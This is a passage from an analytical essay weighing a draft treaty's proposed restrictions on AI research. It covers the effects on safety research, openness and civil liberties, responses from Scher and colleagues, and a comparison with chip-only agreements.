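A ban on better training methods could also stop useful safety research. For example, researchers concerned about safety helped develop training with human feedback to make AI systems do what people want. Companies then used it to turn raw language models into popular products. An official applying Article VIII would have to decide whether to allow such a method before anyone knew its effects. The draft's controlled category leaves room for exceptions, but safety researchers would depend on officials' judgement and have fewer chances to test ideas on new systems.

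AI 2040 presents openness as an advantage here because many more safety researchers could study the latest models and outsiders could check companies' claims. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a defender of the plan warned that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter raised a problem with restricting advanced knowledge to researchers supervised by the American and Chinese governments. If those researchers discovered a very efficient method, both governments would know it, and each could run a superintelligence without telling the other.

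The draft's restrictions would also affect civil liberties. Governments would track people because of what they know, and could punish them for teaching or publishing an idea. A footnote suggests that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. American courts have never settled how far such limits on publishing can go. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

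Critics of Plan A have compared even its tracking of chips to a "global panopticon", and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to them. Rules about research would apply to individuals and what they write, whereas chip rules mostly affect a few manufacturers and the owners of large data centres. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* accepts that giving governments a larger role is a real disadvantage for anyone who expects them to use it badly. It favours tradable permits where possible, but says that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up that way.

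Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They reply that governments already restrict the publication of some nuclear research, and that narrow powers, international oversight and transparency would reduce the danger of abuse. They also think the present course is a greater threat to freedom, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

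That comparison is reasonable if the alternative is no agreement at all. But a hardware-only agreement would also keep a superintelligence out of those few people's hands, as long as building one took many chips. The case for adding a research ban therefore rests on the possibility that training will come to need few chips. Restricting some thousands of researchers would then be much less intrusive than monitoring every home computer, though it would work only if the researchers who mattered were among them.
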